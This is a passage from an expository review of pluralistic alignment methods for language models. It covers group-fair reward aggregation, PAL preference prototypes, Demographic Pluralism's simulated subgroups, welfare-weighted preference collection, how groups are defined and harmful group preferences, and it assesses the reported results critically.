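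Srewa and colleagues propose an adaptive rule that gives each group its own $\alpha_g$, which is larger for groups the model has served badly so far. The rule applies only when the fairness index of the rewards is below 0.9. Otherwise, the program takes the plain average.

Two of the rewards they recommend measure how close Gemma's predicted percentages are to a country's, one using Wasserstein distance and the other cosine similarity. On these measures, Gemma's fairness index was already 0.97 or 0.98 before reinforcement learning, so the adaptive rule would have taken the average. Consistent with this, the adaptive rule and the plain average had the same fairness index, average distance and worst-group distance to two decimal places with either reward.

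The rules did produce different results when Gemma had to rank four answers. One reward, named after the Borda count, gives four points for the right answer in first place, three for the right answer in second place and so on, then divides the total by the maximum of ten.

| Rule during training | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
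| Lowest | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average, but the plain average did slightly better for the worst-served country. (The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-served group, but its table lists that figure as the average.) Training on the lowest reward was meant to help the worst-served group but produced the lowest worst-group score. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. *APPA*, which also takes its rewards from frozen predictors, is designed around the same trade-off between the average and the worst-served group.

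All these rules assume that a reward of 0.6 means the same for every group. Some preferences are harder to satisfy, so a group can have low rewards even when the model serves it nearly as well as possible. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, instead compare each reward with the group's own past rewards. This keeps groups with high rewards from dominating training, but it hides whether one group is worse off than another.

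### PAL: placing a new user among prototypes

PluralLLM starts from groups that somebody has already defined. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, instead learn a few typical sets of preferences, called prototypes, from individuals' choices. In one version of the method, a prototype is an ideal point in a space of responses, and people prefer whichever response is closer to their own ideal. User $i$'s ideal point is a weighted average of the $K$ prototypes $p_k$:

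$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,p_k, \qquad w_{i,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_{i,k} = 1.$$

Suppose the space has a single dimension, the length of a summary, with prototypes at 20 and 100 words. A user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal length of 80 words and would choose a 90-word summary over a 60-word one. For a new user, the program keeps the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights.

The other version lets the ideal depend on the prompt and measures similarity by an inner product. Its score is then a weighted sum of $K$ shared scores, the same form LoRe later used.

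The ICLR conference version of *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.6% accuracy on unseen users after ten examples per user, against about 55% for earlier methods. The test used real Reddit summaries but artificial preferences. A majority of users always wanted the longer summary and a minority always wanted the shorter one, so a single choice was enough to identify a user's type.

The 2024 preprint also ran a test on real annotators' choices between Reddit summaries. For people in the training data, accuracy rose only from 59.3% with one prototype to 59.7% with five, and ten prototypes did no better. Accuracy for new people also hardly changed, but they had supplied no examples and received average weights.

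Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contained little disagreement because annotators had followed strict instructions about what makes a summary good. In a dataset of image preferences that they also used, more than one person had judged 12,487 of the pairs, and they disagreed on only 701. If annotators have to apply a company's criteria, their choices reflect those criteria instead of their own tastes, and a model can't recover those tastes however many prototypes it uses.

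### Demographic Pluralism: building a country from simulated subgroups

GPO needs some answers from a new country, and PAL needs some choices from a new user. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to estimate a country's opinions without survey answers from any country.

For each question, a language model selects which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant, in addition to age and gender. The program combines these characteristics into subgroups and estimates each one's size by multiplying shares from public statistics. If 30% of a country is under 30 and 20% is Muslim, it estimates that Muslims under 30 make up 6%, which is too low if Muslims there tend to be younger than other people. A language model then removes implausible combinations.

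For every remaining subgroup, a model describes a typical person and writes several perspectives that people like this might have on the question. Another model predicts how someone with each perspective would answer. The program averages these predictions within each subgroup and then across subgroups.

One test covered 131 countries and compared this method with others on questions that none of them had trained on. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, averages the answers of several language models, each trained on text from a different community. Cao and colleagues' method fine-tunes a model on real survey answers to other questions. The table shows each method's Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers, where lower is better.

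| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the country's name | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Demographic Pluralism was the best method with three of the four models. Fine-tuning results varied far more across models. With Qwen2.5, fine-tuning did much worse than a simple prompt, so the training probably failed, but with Mistral it produced the best result in the table. Real survey answers therefore seem useful when the training works.

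Wu and colleagues took answer probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which may exaggerate the benefit of simulating subgroups. This setting strongly favours a model's first choice, turning a normal split of 60% and 40% between two answers into about 98% and 2%. A single prompt then puts nearly all the probability on one answer, and averaging many predictions spreads it out again, whether or not the subgroups are realistic. A uniform guess or a simple prompt at the normal temperature would help measure this effect, but the baselines include neither.

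Some evidence does support using subgroups. When Wu and colleagues kept the multiple perspectives but removed the demographic descriptions, results usually got worse. They also checked the predictions against real respondents with the same combination of characteristics, which was possible for 79% of the subgroups. Using several perspectives instead of one reduced the error by 30% for subgroups and 33% for whole countries, so the improvement did not come only from errors cancelling out in the national average.

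Combining the subgroups worked best when they all counted equally, although a country's real distribution weights each subgroup by its size. Wu and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for larger subgroups, so equal weighting reduced the influence of the worst predictions. This is a reason to distrust the predictions for large subgroups, but it doesn't show that small subgroups deserve more influence.

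### Whose preferences to collect

A language model can guess people's preferences from their profiles, but it guesses better for some people than for others. If a developer can ask people about only a fifth of the comparisons, it has to choose whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) treats this choice as a question of social welfare.

They give each person $i$ a utility $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for how accurately the training labels represent that person's preferences. A real label removes the error on one comparison, and the model's guess serves as a pseudo-label for the rest. The value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is approximately

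$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the expected error of the model's guess, $M$ is the number of comparisons per person, $w_i$ is the priority the developer gives person $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The exponent $\rho$ controls how much extra weight goes to people whose preferences the labels represent badly, with no extra weight at $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = -5$, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the same improvement counts about four times as much for a person with a utility of 0.6 as for one with 0.9.

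The program can't measure the error of a guess before asking, so it estimates the error from the predictions of three other language models. If the main model gives a response a 90% chance and the others average 40%, the expected squared error is $0.4 \times 0.1^2 + 0.6 \times 0.9^2 = 0.49$. If the others also average 90%, it is only 0.09. The program therefore tends to ask where the models disagree.

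Ding and colleagues tested this on synthetic users from Singh and colleagues' dataset, with a random tenth of them as a priority group. They trained a language model on 20% real labels and 80% guesses. Its gain in average utility over a model trained only on guesses was 75% to 86% of the gain from training on all the real labels. The best alternative way of choosing questions achieved 50% to 59%. These ranges include results for new users who supplied no labels. The percentages exaggerate the lead, which was only 0.3 to 0.5 points of average utility on a 100-point scale.

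The priorities strongly affected whose labels the program collected. When badly represented people got no extra weight, doubling the weight of the priority group, a tenth of users, sent that group more than a third of the questions. This raised the accuracy of the group's labels by 9 to 10 points but lowered the average accuracy across all users. After training, the priorities made almost no difference. In the two datasets where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, each utility measure varied by at most 0.13 points for users in the training data. The trained model seems to have learned mostly what users have in common, so collecting more labels from one group did little to make the model serve that group better. Because the users and their "real" labels were synthetic, the study doesn't show how the method would work with people.

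### Who defines a group

The result of a rule that counts each group once depends on how people are divided into groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one group into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. In the example with responses A and B, suppose a developer divides group 3 into three regions whose members all feel the same way. Response A's average falls from 0.70 to $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3)/5 = 0.54$, and B now wins. Merging groups 1 and 2 instead would lower A's average to a tie with B.

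Weighting groups by population removes this problem if every person belongs to exactly one group. The US groups in GPO's tests overlap, so a Protestant woman from the South belongs to three of them, and a man with no listed religion may belong to fewer. If the lowest reward is used instead, splitting a group whose members all agree has no effect, but a developer can decide the outcome by defining a very small group.

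PAL avoids predefined groups by learning types of preference from people's choices. But Wu and Bodhwani warn that a type that predicts choices well may not correspond to any real community or lasting set of values. They suggest checking whether the same types appear in different samples of the data and asking people whether the descriptions fit. Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility*, argue that researchers should first explain why pluralism matters in a particular application. For example, there is reason to weight groups by population when estimating public opinion, and to look at the worst-served group when a public service must work for everyone.

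### Disagreement within a group

Treating a group as a unit can repeat the shared reward model's problem on a smaller scale. If 60% of a country prefers a secular reply about grief and 40% a religious one, GPO may predict those figures perfectly. A chatbot that then picks the more popular reply gives everybody the secular one.

A model can also score well for a country while making large errors about groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one half of a population and 20% of the other half choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each half.

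Using smaller groups reduces this problem but leaves fewer respondents in each, so chance differences are easier to mistake for real ones. Wu and Bodhwani recommend pulling the estimates for small groups towards those for larger ones, and testing models on questions where groups agree. A model that predicts a difference that doesn't exist on such a question is relying on a stereotype. Demographic Pluralism represents disagreement in another way, with several perspectives per subgroup. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its plausibility filter can remove real minorities, and say the results should not replace surveys or consultation with the people concerned.

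When individuals can supply their own examples, the predictor can treat each person as a group of one. This gives the 40% a religious reply, but it doesn't help with decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as a chatbot's default answer or the rules for what it refuses to say.

### Harmful preferences

If a group's examples express contempt for a minority, an accurate predictor will give higher scores to contemptuous replies. A model that matches a population's answers will also repeat a harmful opinion as often as its members hold it.

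Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting distributional pluralism to a range of reasonable answers and forbidding some kinds of steering, such as towards hate speech. They recognise that someone must then decide what counts as reasonable, and that the decision may be subjective or arbitrary. Predicting the groups' preferences can't settle this, because the groups may also disagree about where the limit should be.

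Training a model on raters' disagreements can make it safer. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found that training on all the raters' judgements reduced toxic output by about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. This may be because a majority vote discards objections from the people a reply would hurt. If two of five raters find a joke about their religion hateful and the other three see nothing wrong with it, the vote records the joke as harmless.
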